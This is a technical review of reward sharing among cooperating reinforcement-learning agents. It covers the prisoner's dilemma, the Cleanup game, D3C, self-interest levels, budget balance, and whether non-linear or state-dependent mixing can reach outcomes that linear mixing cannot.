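# Non-linear and state-dependent reward sharing among cooperating learning agents

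## Reward sharing between learning agents and the forms a mixture can take

Reward sharing, or reward mixing, is a way to make separately learning agents cooperate by training each one on a combination of several agents' rewards instead of its own reward alone. The combination is usually a weighted sum with fixed weights, but researchers have also tried products and minimums of the agents' rewards, and weights that change with the state of the environment.

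### Rewards, policies and games

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects over an episode (one run of the task), r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 and so on, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. The value function gives the return an agent can expect, on average, from a given state under a given policy. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives these definitions and describes the aim of learning as finding a policy with the highest possible expected return.

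The standard model for several agents is the Markov game. All agents act at once, the next state depends on the current state and everyone's actions, and each agent i has its own reward r_i. Agents often see only part of the state. Because they are part of one another's environment, whenever one agent improves its policy, the others face a slightly different problem. Du and colleagues call a game cooperative if all agents have the same reward, competitive if the rewards sum to zero, and mixed-motive if the agents' interests partly agree and partly clash. Reward sharing is mostly a tool for mixed-motive games, because when all rewards are already identical, a weighted average of them is the same reward.

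The best-known mixed-motive game is the prisoner's dilemma. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give it these numbers, with the row player's reward first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a reward of 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. So two selfish players both defect and get 1 each, when they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone.

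A social dilemma is any situation like this, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly although all would do better if all cooperated. Leibo and colleagues define it precisely with inequalities. Mutual cooperation must give more reward than mutual defection, cooperating alone, or taking turns at exploiting each other (3 + 3 > 4 + 0). There must also be a motive to defect, which can be greed (4 > 3) or fear (1 > 0). The prisoner's dilemma has both. They apply the same inequalities to Markov games, where cooperation is a property of a whole policy rather than a single move.

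If each player gives a fraction w of its reward to the other, cooperating against a cooperator still yields 3, but defecting yields only 4(1 − w). Against a defector, cooperating yields 4w and defecting yields 1. When w is above one quarter, cooperating is the better choice in both cases, so mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. Sharing redistributes reward between the players without changing the total in each cell of the table.

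The price of anarchy measures how much a group loses through selfish play. It is the total loss in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest total loss possible, so a value of 1 means that even the worst equilibrium is as good as the group can do. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with four drivers and two routes from start to finish. Each route has one stretch that takes 10 minutes multiplied by the number of cars on it and another that always takes 45 minutes. At first, two drivers take each route, and everyone arrives after 65 minutes. An instant shortcut is then added between the two congestible stretches. Each driver gains by switching to it if the others stay put, so all four end up on it, and the trip takes 80 minutes. This is Braess's paradox, and the price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.23. The definition assumes positive losses, which suits commuting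 times better than games scored in points. For such games, Gemp and colleagues replace the ratio with a difference.

### The Cleanup game

Much of the evidence on reward sharing comes from one grid game, Cleanup. Agents move around a map with an apple field in one place and a river in another. Eating an apple gives a reward of 1. As waste builds up in the river, apples grow more slowly and eventually stop growing. Agents can clean the river, but cleaning earns no reward. Each agent earns the most by staying among the apples while others clean, but if every agent does this, the apples run out.

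Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used five agents. In their version, new waste appears with probability 0.5 at each time step until it covers 40% of the river, the point at which no apples grow. Every episode starts with waste at that level, so no agent gets any reward until one of them has done some cleaning. The agents can also fine each other with a beam, which subtracts 1 from the reward of the agent that fires and 50 from that of the agent it hits.

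Later work mostly uses seven agents. In *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games for groups of agents, cleaning works only at close range, so an agent must leave the orchard to clean and cannot collect apples while it is away. The beam removes any agent it hits from the game for 50 steps instead of fining it. Apples grow best when two agents clean at the same time. The collection also includes test scenarios in which trained agents meet unfamiliar bots, some of which never clean and some of which clean only if others do.

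In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the game to run fast on graphics processors. In their version, the river stays clean for the first 50 steps, then one tile becomes polluted with probability 0.5 per step, and at least three agents must clean for apples to grow. To identify the kind of dilemma the game poses, they compared what one more cooperator or defector would earn alongside different numbers of cooperators. They found that the motive to defect is greed, since an agent earns more by free-riding once enough others are cleaning. Returns are not comparable across versions of the game because the rules differ.

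Two scores recur in these experiments. One is the collective return, the sum of what all agents earned. The other is equality, which Hughes and colleagues compute from the agents' returns R_1, …, R_N as one minus the Gini coefficient:

E = 1 − (Σ_i Σ_j |R_i − R_j|) / (2N Σ_i R_i)

It equals 1 when all agents earn the same. Both scores matter because a group can do very well in Cleanup while the same two agents stand in the river for the whole episode and earn nothing.

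### Why not simply reward the whole team?

A designer normally has a global objective for the group and agents whose individual rewards made sense when they were written. In *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*, Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) give the example of self-driving cars. Minimising the passenger's travel time is a sensible goal for one car, but a city full of such cars can still run into Braess's paradox. They propose keeping the existing rewards and adjusting them slightly through sharing. This leaves fewer possibilities to search than writing new rewards from scratch, and they hope it will make use of skills the agents already have.

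The obvious adjustment is to give every agent the team's total reward. In theory this ends the dilemma, since no agent can then gain at the group's expense, but it makes learning harder. In seven-agent Cleanup, an agent on the team reward scores a point whenever any of the seven eats an apple, and most of those apples have nothing to do with what it just did. Agents can't tell from the team's total whose action earned the reward, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Du and colleagues add that some agents may become complacent and leave the work to the rest, which researchers call the lazy agent problem.

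Guo and colleagues have figures for how much this can matter. In their reward exchange, agent i keeps a share k of its own reward and spreads the rest evenly over the n − 1 others, so that it learns from

k·r_i + ((1 − k)/(n − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} r_j

Guo and colleagues varied how much each agent counts another agent's reward relative to its own, from 0 (selfish) to 1 (team reward). With seven agents, a ratio of 0.5 means that each keeps a quarter of its reward and gives an eighth to each of the other six. In Cleanup, the mean returns were 0 for selfish agents, 1,260 at a ratio of 0.25, 1,780 at 0.5, 1,310 at 0.75 and 970 with the full team reward. Returns varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 340 at the best setting), but the mean for the team reward was well below the best. The researchers hypothesize that the credit assignment problem causes this gap, but did not test that separately.

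The best amount of sharing depends on the game and has to be found by experiment. In Gift Refinement, another game from the same suite, tokens triple in number when one agent gives them to another. Partial sharing did worse there than the team reward: returns rose from 105 for selfish agents to 342 at a sharing level of 0.75 and 505 with the team reward.

The team total also doesn't reflect how reward is divided among the agents. In the five-agent game, Gemp and colleagues observed that agents trained on this total always split into three that ate and two that cleaned. Kwon and colleagues saw the same pattern with seven agents, two or three of which cleaned constantly. This division is a failure if the designer cares about fairness, however many apples the group eats. Hughes and colleagues add that the rewards of all agents may not be available, for example for privacy reasons, and that agents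 trained on a group reward adapt too closely to their training partners.

### The general form of a mixture

All of these arrangements fit one template. Write r_1, …, r_n for the agents' rewards and s for the state of the environment. Agent i then learns from

F_i(r_1, …, r_n; s)

in place of r_i, and a sharing scheme is a choice of the functions F_i. Selfish learning is F_i = r_i, and the team reward is F_i = r_1 + … + r_n.

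Linear mixing trains each agent i on a fixed weighted sum of all the agents' rewards, F_i = Σ_j A_ji r_j. In the mixing matrix A, the entry A_ij is the share of agent i's reward that goes to agent j. Row i shows how agent i's reward is divided, and column i lists the weights on the rewards agent i learns from. Gemp and colleagues give a three-agent example in which the first column is 0.9, 0.3, 0.5, so agent 1 keeps nine tenths of its own reward and receives three tenths of agent 2's and half of agent 3's. Reward exchange is a special case in which a single number sets the shares for every agent. If there are n agents and every entry is 1/n, each agent learns from the team average.

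**Weights that change during training.** The weights can change during training and still be the same in every state. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 with a team of five agents, had a "team spirit" setting τ that its developers raised by hand from 0.3 to 1.0. By Gemp and colleagues' formula, each agent's weight was 1 − 0.8τ on its own reward and 0.2τ on each teammate's. Each agent therefore went from a weight of 0.76 on its own reward and 0.06 on each teammate's to 0.2 on all five. D3C, the method of Gemp and colleagues, has no such schedule. Each agent starts with 99% of the weight on its own reward and learns its row of the matrix during training. At any given moment in training, both systems use ordinary linear mixing.

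**Weights that depend on the state.** Here F_i = Σ_j A_ji(s) r_j, and the weights can change from step to step within an episode. In Cleanup, such a rule could pass most of the apple rewards to the agents standing in the river when it is dirty, and let the agents eating apples keep everything when it is clean. A fixed matrix has to use the same shares in both situations. In a given state, the mixture is still linear in the rewards, so doubling all of them doubles the result. LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others) is similar in that each agent has a neural network that sets how much reward to give the others at every step, based on the environment and their actions. However, this is new reward, not a share of what the giver has earned.

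**Non-linear functions.** In a non-linear mixture the effect of one agent's reward depends on how large its own or the others' rewards are. Hughes and colleagues took theirs from a model of human fairness in economics:

F_i = r_i − (α/(N − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} max(r_j − r_i, 0) − (β/(N − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} max(r_i − r_j, 0)

The α term penalises an agent for being behind others, and the β term penalises it for being ahead. With two agents, the one that is ahead learns from (1 − β)r_i + βr_j, which increases with the other's reward. The one that is behind learns from (1 + α)r_i − αr_j, which decreases as the other's reward increases, so no single weighted sum can represent both cases.

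The more recent *CoRe-MARL* (2026) gives all agents one shared reward based on the fraction of demand that each service centre meets. It adds the lowest of these fractions, then subtracts the average gap between centres and a further penalty if service across the network falls below a threshold. This penalty is meant to stop the centres from achieving equality by all serving equally badly. The inputs are service levels rather than the agents' own rewards, but the minimum and the threshold are typical of non-linear schemes.

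A scheme can be both non-linear and state-dependent. The inputs to F can be the rewards at each step, the returns of a whole episode, or the expected returns. The order of mixing rewards and adding them over time makes no difference for a weighted sum with fixed weights, but it does for a minimum. For example, if two agents take turns to eat one apple each, the smaller reward is 0 at every step, while the smaller undiscounted return is 1.

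### Budget balance and the origin of the question

A sharing scheme is budget-balanced if the mixed rewards have the same total as the original rewards. For a mixing matrix with non-negative entries, this means that every row sums to 1. Gemp and colleagues insist on budget balance because it makes any improvement in the mixed game an improvement in the original game too. They criticize several earlier schemes, including LIO, for adding reward from an unexplained source.

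Money burning drops this requirement and lets some reward or loss disappear. In the version that Kwon and colleagues study, a row of the matrix may sum to less than 1. The fairness formula above also burns reward, but not in a fixed proportion. If two agents earn 4 and 0, the penalties remove 4α from one and 4β from the other, and the total drops from 4 to 4 − 4(α + β). Whether this is acceptable depends on what the rewards are, because burning them makes someone poorer if they stand for actual payments but not if they are only training signals inside a computer.

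The mathematics of D3C already allows for more than weighted sums. Gemp and colleagues first define a general transformation of the agents' losses, with the sole condition that the total stays the same, and then restrict it to linear mixtures "for simplicity". They note that their theoretical bounds do not depend on that restriction.

In a paper also presented at a workshop of the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kwon and colleagues asked whether learned linear mixing can steer a group towards goals other than the highest total reward. They found that it can reach some and not others. Several of the goals they tried were non-linear, such as total reward minus a measure of inequality, but the sharing rule was always linear. For future work, they suggested more sophisticated ways to share rewards, such as "non-linear combinations of agent rewards" and "state-dependent reward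 mixtures". They gave no formula for either and reported no experiments with them.

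## Linear mixing, how its weights are learned and which outcomes it cannot reach

A mixing matrix for n agents has n² entries, and in early systems people chose them. OpenAI's developers raised the team spirit of their Dota 2 agents by hand. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a target instead of weights. They took the idea of social value orientation from psychology, where it describes how a person likes to divide rewards between self and others. Agent i had a preferred angle θ* and learned from

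r_i − w·|θ* − θ|

where θ is the arctangent of the other agents' average reward divided by agent i's own. An agent with a target of 0° wants all the reward for itself, and one with a target of 90° wants it all to go to the others. The penalty depends on the ratio of the rewards, so this is not strictly a weighted sum. In five-agent Cleanup, populations in which every agent had a target of 90° earned a collective return of 564 on average, while populations whose targets varied around 75° earned 1,939. The researchers still had to pick the angles and the weight w themselves.

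### D3C

In D3C (decentralized, differentiable, dynamic compromise), the agents find the weights themselves. Gemp and colleagues look for the matrix A whose mixed game has the lowest price of anarchy, subject to non-negative entries and rows that sum to 1. The objective can include a penalty of −ν log A_ii for each agent, which grows as the agent keeps less of its own reward, but they set ν to zero in most of their experiments.

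Nobody can compute the price of anarchy of a large game, because that takes both the worst equilibrium and the best outcome of the whole game. Gemp and colleagues therefore use a local version. At any moment in training, the agents' policies together form a point in the space of joint strategies, and one learning step by everyone moves that point a little. They consider only the line between the old point and the new one, and divide the total loss in the worst equilibrium on that line by the lowest total loss on it. For a small step size Δt, they prove that this ratio is at most

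max_i { 1 + Δt · max(0, d/dt log f_i + ‖∇_i f_i‖² / (μ̄ f_i)) }

Here f_i is agent i's mixed loss, ∇_i f_i is the gradient of that loss with respect to agent i's own strategy, and μ̄ is a constant the user picks. The first term inside the bracket is the rate at which the agent's loss is growing, relative to the size of the loss. The second term is close to zero when μ̄ is large. So if no agent's mixed loss is rising, the bound is about 1 and there is nothing to fix locally. Otherwise the bound depends on the agent whose loss is rising fastest relative to its size. Each agent is trying to lower its own loss, so a rising loss is a sign that the other agents' learning is raising it.

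The proof assumes positive losses and gradients that do not change too abruptly. The bound is exact in some games, but Gemp and colleagues do not expect it to be close in general.

The maximum of a set of non-negative numbers is never larger than their sum, so each agent can reduce its own term of the sum without a central coordinator. In practice, Gemp and colleagues drop the logarithm, which allows negative losses, and replace the second term with a constant ε. Agent i then adjusts its row of the matrix to reduce max(0, df_i/dt + ε). This row sets which other agents receive a share of its losses, so changing it changes what those agents learn to reduce. Each agent therefore keeps its weights while its losses improve and shifts them when its losses get worse. Gemp and colleagues compare this rule to win-stay, lose-shift, a well-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

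Calculating df_i/dt exactly requires access to the other agents' loss functions, which a reinforcement learner does not have. It runs a trial instead:

1. The agent picks a random direction u of length 1 and nudges its weights from A_i to softmax(log A_i + δu). The softmax function keeps them positive and makes them sum to 1.
2. It keeps the nudged weights for a random number τ of training updates, between 5 and 10 in Cleanup. Meanwhile all agents announce their rewards and learn from the mixtures.
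3. It compares its mean return G during the trial with G_b, the mean return from the trial before.
4. It moves its original weights in the direction opposite to u, by an amount proportional to max(0, (G_b − G)/τ + ε). With ε = 0, this means that it reverses if its return has fallen and otherwise makes no change.

In Cleanup, ε was 100, so only a rise of at least 500 in mean return would have left the weights unchanged. The weights moved away from nearly every change tried, slightly further after a bad trial than after a good one. Because the directions are random, the part of the movement that is the same size in every trial cancels out over many trials, leaving a slow drift away from changes that lower the return. All agents also run their trials at the same time, so one agent's return can fall because of another's trial. The method relies on these errors averaging out.

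On the road network with Braess's paradox, selfish learners all took the shortcut and travelled for 80 minutes. With D3C, the average trip came close to the optimum of 65 minutes while the shortcut stayed open. Gemp and colleagues also generated 1,000 random networks with the same paradox, and D3C shortened trips there too. Both experiments used exact gradients rather than trials.

The trial method was also tested on harder games. In Coins, a two-player grid game, a player earns 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin belongs to the other player, that player loses 2. D3C agents came close to the best possible return, although they sometimes went back to stealing for a while before cooperating again. In five-agent Cleanup, D3C produced higher collective and individual returns than selfish learning across ten training runs. The agents took turns cleaning and all ended with a positive return,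 which is fairer than the permanent split into eaters and cleaners that the team reward produced.

Because each agent has a whole row of weights, D3C can also discover teams. Gemp and colleagues simulated an election with two parties of two candidates each, in which candidates harm their own party by attacking each other in the primary. After 1,000 steps, each candidate put a weight of about 0.46 on both itself and its party colleague and about 0.04 on each candidate in the other party, and the parties still competed with each other.

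A local method can get stuck short of the best outcome. Suppose that two players each choose between two options, and that their total loss is 0 if they choose the same one, −0.75 for one of the two mismatched pairs and −1 for the other. Even if they share losses equally from the start, gradient descent from a random starting point ends at −0.75 instead of −1 in three cases out of seven. Neither player's loss is rising there, so nothing triggers a change in D3C.

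Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) raise two further objections. D3C trades the group's loss off against the amount of sharing, so it may not reach the best outcome, and they point out that it earned less than fully cooperative agents in the grid games. Players may also fail to settle on the same equilibrium, even if all equilibria are equally good.

### How much sharing is enough?

Willis and colleagues ask how much of its own reward each agent can keep while still having cooperation as its best choice, whatever the others do. In the simplest version, the agents exchange rewards as in the experiments of Guo and colleagues, and each keeps a share k of its own. The largest k that meets this condition is the game's self-interest level. It is 3/4 for the prisoner's dilemma in the previous section, because each player has to give away at least a quarter of its reward. A high level means that agents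 need to share only a little of their reward.

In a social dilemma as Willis and colleagues define it, each additional act of cooperation raises the group's total reward. The level is therefore never below 1/n, because at k = 1/n every agent learns from the average of all rewards, and cooperating always raises that average.

Equal sharing, however, can make players give away more of their reward than necessary. Willis and colleagues compare two three-player games in which defecting earns a player 1 and cooperating gives the others a total of 3. In the first game, the 3 is split between both of the others. In the second, it all goes to the next player in a circle. With equal sharing, the self-interest level is 3/5 in both games. A player who keeps 3/5 of its reward gains 0.6 by defecting, and by cooperating it gets back a fifth of the 3 it gives the others, which is also 0.6. But in the circular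 game each player benefits from only one other player's cooperation, so it needs to give only that player a quarter of its reward and can keep 3/4.

This difference grows with the size of the group. By Willis and colleagues' formulas, seven players in a circle can keep only a third of their rewards if they share equally, but three quarters if they share only with the player they depend on.

For any game with a known payoff table, a linear program finds the best matrix. It maximises the smallest diagonal entry while requiring that each row sums to 1 and that no player gains by defecting, whatever the others do. The second requirement adds one constraint for each player and each combination of the others' choices. That makes n·2^(n−1) constraints, which is 448 for seven players and more than ten million for twenty.

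Equal sharing also fails when players must take different actions to maximize the group's total reward. Willis and colleagues construct a three-player game in which the total is 7 if two players cooperate and 6 if all three do. Equal sharing leaves the players interchangeable, so it can't single out the one who should defect. A matrix with different rows can assign that role if the players agree on the roles beforehand, but each player then keeps only 3/11 of its own reward.

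### Estimates for games without a payoff table

Games like Cleanup have too many policies to list in a payoff table, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate the self-interest level by training agents. They first train the agents on their own rewards, adding players one at a time until the group is complete. Then they lower k in stages of 9,000 episodes each and look for the point at which the group reaches its best performance. They start with selfish agents because, if sharing rewards can move a group away from poor policies it has already learned, the result is unlikely to depend on favourable starting conditions.

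In Commons Harvest, seven agents eat apples that grow back faster when more apples are left nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. Without sharing, groups of up to four managed the apples well, but groups of five or more stripped the patches. With sharing, the full group's mean return was 295 when agents kept 33% of their rewards and 540 when they kept 29%, so the estimated self-interest level is between 0.29 and 0.33. Even with sharing, the seven agents coordinated poorly and together collected less than a single agent alone on the map.

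For Cleanup, the estimate is 0.25 to 0.29. The mean return over five training runs per setting was 3,646 at k = 0.33, 4,173 at 0.29 and 4,613 at 0.25, and did not improve further at lower k. The estimate depends on the significance threshold. The researchers used a threshold of 0.1, so they ruled out 0.29 with a p-value of 0.06. With the more common threshold of 0.05, the estimate would have been 0.29 to 0.33, the same as for Commons Harvest. Agents that had only trained alone, and so had no selfish group habits to unlearn, learned to cooperate with slightly less sharing, though more slowly.

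In a recording of one Cleanup group, three agents at first cleaned the river when each episode began, left as soon as apples appeared and came back only when the apples had run out. After training with reward exchange, one of the three cleaned full-time. It ate no apples, and its only reward was its share of the others' rewards.

Guo and colleagues similarly looked, in each of nine games, for the smallest exchange ratio that gave at least 95% of the best return they found. They tried ratios from 0 (selfish) to 1 (team reward) in steps of 0.25.

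| Game | Return of selfish agents | Smallest sufficient ratio | Return at that ratio | Return with team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coop Mining | 446 | 0.25 | 727 | 726 |
| Coins | 39 | 0.5 | 162 | 164 |
| Cleanup | 0 | 0.5 | 1,780 | 970 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 0.5 | 415 | 398 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 | 0.5 | 260 | 227 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 0.75 | 323 | 338 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 0.75 | 328 | 342 |
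| Harvest: Open | 67 | 1 | 420 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 1 | 505 | 505 |

The ratio of 0.5 in Cleanup corresponds to k = 0.25, so the two studies agree well even though they used different versions of the game. The three Harvest games differ in their maps. The open map needs the most sharing, probably because it has no walls to protect a patch from greedy agents.

Sharing helped a lot in Guo and colleagues' mushroom game but slightly lowered returns in Willis and colleagues' version, which Willis and colleagues concluded is not a social dilemma. Red mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them, while green ones reward everyone, and eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. Even a selfish agent therefore gains from eating green ones, since the others will later eat more of them too. Willis and colleagues' agents learned this because the researchers added players gradually.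 A full group trained from the start ate almost only red mushrooms and earned little. The same difficulty in learning may explain why sharing helped so much in Guo and colleagues' version. If so, the amount of sharing a game seems to need depends on how hard the game is to learn as well as how far the agents' interests conflict.

### Weights learned by a second policy

Such sweeps need new training for every setting and only cover rules with a single parameter. *Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams* (Tilbury and Radke, 2025) gives each agent a second policy that chooses its weights. In its experiments, six agents play Cleanup in three teams of two. Agent i keeps a share ψ_i of its reward, puts a share φ_i into its team's pool and puts the rest, ω_i, into a pool for the whole group. It then receives reward from each pool in proportion to the share it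 chose to contribute. If it sets φ_i to 0.4 and its teammate chooses 0.2, it receives two thirds of the team's pool. Each pool distributes everything it takes in, so the scheme is budget-balanced, and an agent that contributes a smaller share also gets less back.

The second policy acts once every 96 episodes. It takes the current shares as input and picks new ones from a fixed list. It learns from the average mixed reward that follows, using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each option. Between its decisions, the agents learn from ordinary linear mixtures.

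Tilbury and Radke started all agents with all their reward in the group pool. Over 340 million time steps, agents that could adjust their shares earned 34.2% more than agents that kept this arrangement throughout. Agents under a simpler fixed scheme, which shared rewards only among teammates, earned slightly more than the adjusting agents, but their rewards were less equal. Tilbury and Radke then gave new agents the learned weights and kept those weights fixed. These agents earned the most, slightly more than with team sharing, and their rewards were much more equal. The search evidently found good weights, but the adjusting agents earned less because their rewards kept changing while they learned. The weights also differed between agents, so a manual search over a single shared setting would have missed them.

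### Targets out of reach in a two-player game

So far the goal has been a high total reward, perhaps fairly divided. Kwon and colleagues ask which other outcomes fixed weights can produce, using a game simple enough to solve by hand. Two players choose numbers x_1 and x_2 between 0 and 1, and their losses are

ℓ_1 = x_1² + (x_2 − 1)²

ℓ_2 = x_2² + (x_1 − 1)²

Each number acts as a contribution that increases the loss of the player who chooses it and reduces the other player's loss. Selfish players both choose 0 and lose 1 each. If both chose 1/2, they would lose 1/2 each, the lowest possible total, so the game is a smooth version of the prisoner's dilemma.

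With a mixing matrix A, player 1 minimises A_11 ℓ_1 + A_21 ℓ_2. The only parts it can influence are A_11 x_1² + A_21 (x_1 − 1)². Setting the derivative to zero gives A_11 x_1 = A_21 (1 − x_1), and the same calculation works for player 2. The equilibrium is

x_1 = A_21/(A_11 + A_21)

x_2 = A_12/(A_12 + A_22)

Each player's contribution is therefore the fraction of its total weight that lies on the other player's loss. Selfish weights give (0, 0), and equal weights give (1/2, 1/2).

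Now suppose that the designer wants (0.2, 0.7). For x_1 to be below 1/2, player 1 must put more weight on its own loss than on player 2's, so A_11 > A_21. For x_2 to be above 1/2, player 2 must put more weight on player 1's loss than on its own, so A_12 > A_22. Adding the two inequalities gives

A_11 + A_12 > A_21 + A_22

But these are the two row sums, which must both equal 1 under budget balance, so no matrix can satisfy this. Targets with x_1 above 1/2 and x_2 below it are impossible for the same reason. The two contributions must both be below 1/2, both above it, or both exactly 1/2. Kwon and colleagues prove that every target in the two permitted squares has a matrix that leads to it, and that no target outside them does.

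An outcome is efficient if neither player's loss can go down without the other's going up. In this game the efficient outcomes are those where x_1 + x_2 = 1, and budget-balanced mixing can reach only one of them, the even split (1/2, 1/2). The others all favour one player, and to reach them both players would have to put more weight on that player's loss than on the other's. Budget balance prevents this because it gives each loss the same total weight, however the players divide it between them.

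Money burning removes the obstacle. Take

A_11 = 0.3, A_12 = 0.7

A_21 = 0.075, A_22 = 0.3

Then x_1 = 0.075/0.375 = 0.2 and x_2 = 0.7/1 = 0.7, as intended. The first row still sums to 1, but the second sums to 0.375, so 62.5% of player 2's loss disappears from training. Other matrices reach the same target, but all of them omit more than half of player 2's loss. Player 2 also does much worse than player 1 at this target, with a loss of 1.13 against 0.13.

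Kwon and colleagues prove that, if money burning is allowed, then for every possible target in this game some matrix leads the players to it. A designer can then steer the players even to outcomes that are bad for both.

They also ran D3C on a grid of targets, three times each, using the budget-balanced matrix and replacing the total loss with the squared distance between the players' choices and the target. D3C came close to the reachable targets. Its loss was still low on the unreachable ones, though it rose with distance from the permitted squares. A low loss is weak evidence of success here, because an unreachable target often has a permitted point nearby. For the target (0.2, 0.7), the players can get as close as they like to (0.2, 0.5), where the squared distance is only 0.04, but player 2 then contributes much less than the designer wanted.

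Another test included the penalty for moving away from selfish weights. Stronger penalties increased both the distance to the target and the players' average loss, because they pulled play towards (0, 0), where selfish players end up. That point is far from most of the targets and is also bad for the players.

### Zero-sum games and shared objectives

Kwon and colleagues use a zero-sum game, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. The players choose real numbers x_1 and x_2, and their losses are ℓ_1 = x_1x_2 and ℓ_2 = −x_1x_2. The only equilibrium is (0, 0). Selfish players that follow their gradients circle around this point without reaching it. The question is whether sharing can make them converge to it.

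With mixing, player 1 learns from (A_11 − A_21)x_1x_2 and player 2 from (A_12 − A_22)x_1x_2. If both follow their gradients, their squared distance from the equilibrium changes at a rate proportional to

−[(A_11 + A_12) − (A_21 + A_22)] · x_1x_2

The bracket again contains the difference between the row sums. Under budget balance this difference is zero, so the players get no closer to the equilibrium, even if the matrix changes over time. Actual learning is slightly worse because its steps are finite, and a step at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium always ends a little further from it.

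If the players can burn losses, the bracket no longer has to be zero, but a fixed matrix still fails. The product x_1x_2 is positive in some regions and negative in others, so a matrix that draws the players in from one region pushes them out in the next. The matrix has to change with the sign of the product so that it always burns part of the winnings of whoever is currently ahead. It should burn part of player 2's loss while x_1x_2 is positive and part of player 1's while it is negative. The weights then depend on the losses, so this rule is no longer linear mixing in the sense used here.

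In the last case, all agents already have the same loss g. Any mixture gives agent i the loss g multiplied by the sum of column i. A positive multiplier can make an agent learn faster or slower, which Kwon and colleagues compare to a change in the learning rate, but it doesn't change the equilibria. If the designer later wants such a group to pursue a different goal, no choice of weights will help, with or without money burning. Kwon and colleagues therefore limited the rest of their experiments to mixed-motive games, where the agents' rewards differ enough for a mixture to create new incentives.

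## What a non-linear sharing rule can add in theory

Under budget balance, no mixing matrix can lead the players in Kwon and colleagues' two-player game to a target such as (0.2, 0.7). A non-linear rule can change the weight it puts on each loss from one outcome to the next. At any one equilibrium, however, the agents respond only to the weights that apply there, and for a large class of non-linear rules those weights form an ordinary mixing matrix.

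### The local-slope argument

The following argument is this reference's own. Agent i learns from a mixed loss F_i(ℓ_1, …, ℓ_n), and the rule meets four conditions:

- Each F_i is smooth.
- No F_i falls when any agent's loss rises.
- The rule is budget-balanced.
- The mixed losses depend on the original losses and nothing else.

At an equilibrium, agent i cannot lower its mixed loss by changing its own strategy slightly in either direction. By the chain rule, this means that

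Σ_j A_ji · ∇_i ℓ_j = 0, where A_ji = ∂F_i/∂ℓ_j

Here ∇_i ℓ_j is the gradient of agent j's loss with respect to agent i's strategy, and A_ji is the slope of F_i with respect to ℓ_j at the equilibrium losses. The second condition makes every A_ji non-negative. Budget balance means F_1 + … + F_n = ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_n, and differentiating with respect to ℓ_j gives A_j1 + … + A_jn = 1. The slopes therefore form a matrix with non-negative entries and rows that sum to 1, and the equation above is the equilibrium condition for linear mixing with that matrix.

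If every loss is convex in each agent's own strategy, the condition is also sufficient, so the linear mixture has the same equilibrium. The argument also holds at the edge of a strategy's range, where inequalities replace the equation. The losses in the two-player game are convex, so smooth rules of this kind add no new equilibria there. Without convexity, the point might be a maximum of some agent's loss under a linear mixture with the same slopes, and then it would not be an equilibrium of that mixture.

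Iwata, in *Team production and constant share*, proved a similar result for workers who each receive a fraction of a common income, where the fractions may vary with the amount. Iwata showed that every outcome of a budget-balanced rule of this kind is also an outcome of some rule with constant fractions. A worker has a stronger incentive if its fraction grows with income, but then other fractions must shrink, and the changes cancel out in the total. Nandeibam (2002), in *Sharing rules in teams*, concluded that a team dividing its output need only consider linear rules, or piecewise linear ones if its members have limited liability, meaning a cap on what they can be made to pay.

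### Relaxing the conditions

If only the smoothness assumption is dropped, the mixed losses can have kinks but cannot jump. When ℓ_1 rises by 0.1, no mixed loss falls and their sum rises by 0.1, so none can rise by more than 0.1. At a kink, the slope depends on the direction of the change, so the slopes that keep one agent in place need not belong to the same matrix as those that keep another in place. This might allow new outcomes in games with many agents.

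In the two-player game, a non-linear sharing rule cannot make (0.2, 0.7) an equilibrium. Near this point, raising x_1 changes the two losses by +0.4 and −1.6 per unit, and lowering x_2 changes them by +0.6 and −1.4. If (0.2, 0.7) were an equilibrium, player 1's mixed loss F_1 would not fall when x_1 rises. F_1 would not fall when x_2 drops either, because lowering x_2 leaves both losses higher than raising x_1 by the same amount. Player 2's mixed loss F_2 would also not fall when x_2 drops, or player 2 would lower x_2. But lowering x_2 reduces the total loss by 0.8 per unit, so F_1 or F_2 must fall, which is a contradiction. A similar comparison rules out every target with one contribution above 1/2 and the other below it.

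**Negative slopes.** If a mixed loss may fall when an original loss rises, a non-linear rule can reach the target. One such rule is

F_1 = −0.7ℓ_1 − 3.3ℓ_2 + 1.25(ℓ_1 − ℓ_2)²

F_2 = 1.7ℓ_1 + 4.3ℓ_2 − 1.25(ℓ_1 − ℓ_2)²

F_1 and F_2 add up to ℓ_1 + ℓ_2. When x_2 = 0.7, F_1 equals x_1² − 0.4x_1 plus a constant, so it is lowest at x_1 = 0.2. When x_1 = 0.2, F_2 equals x_2² − 1.4x_2 plus a constant, so it is lowest at x_2 = 0.7.

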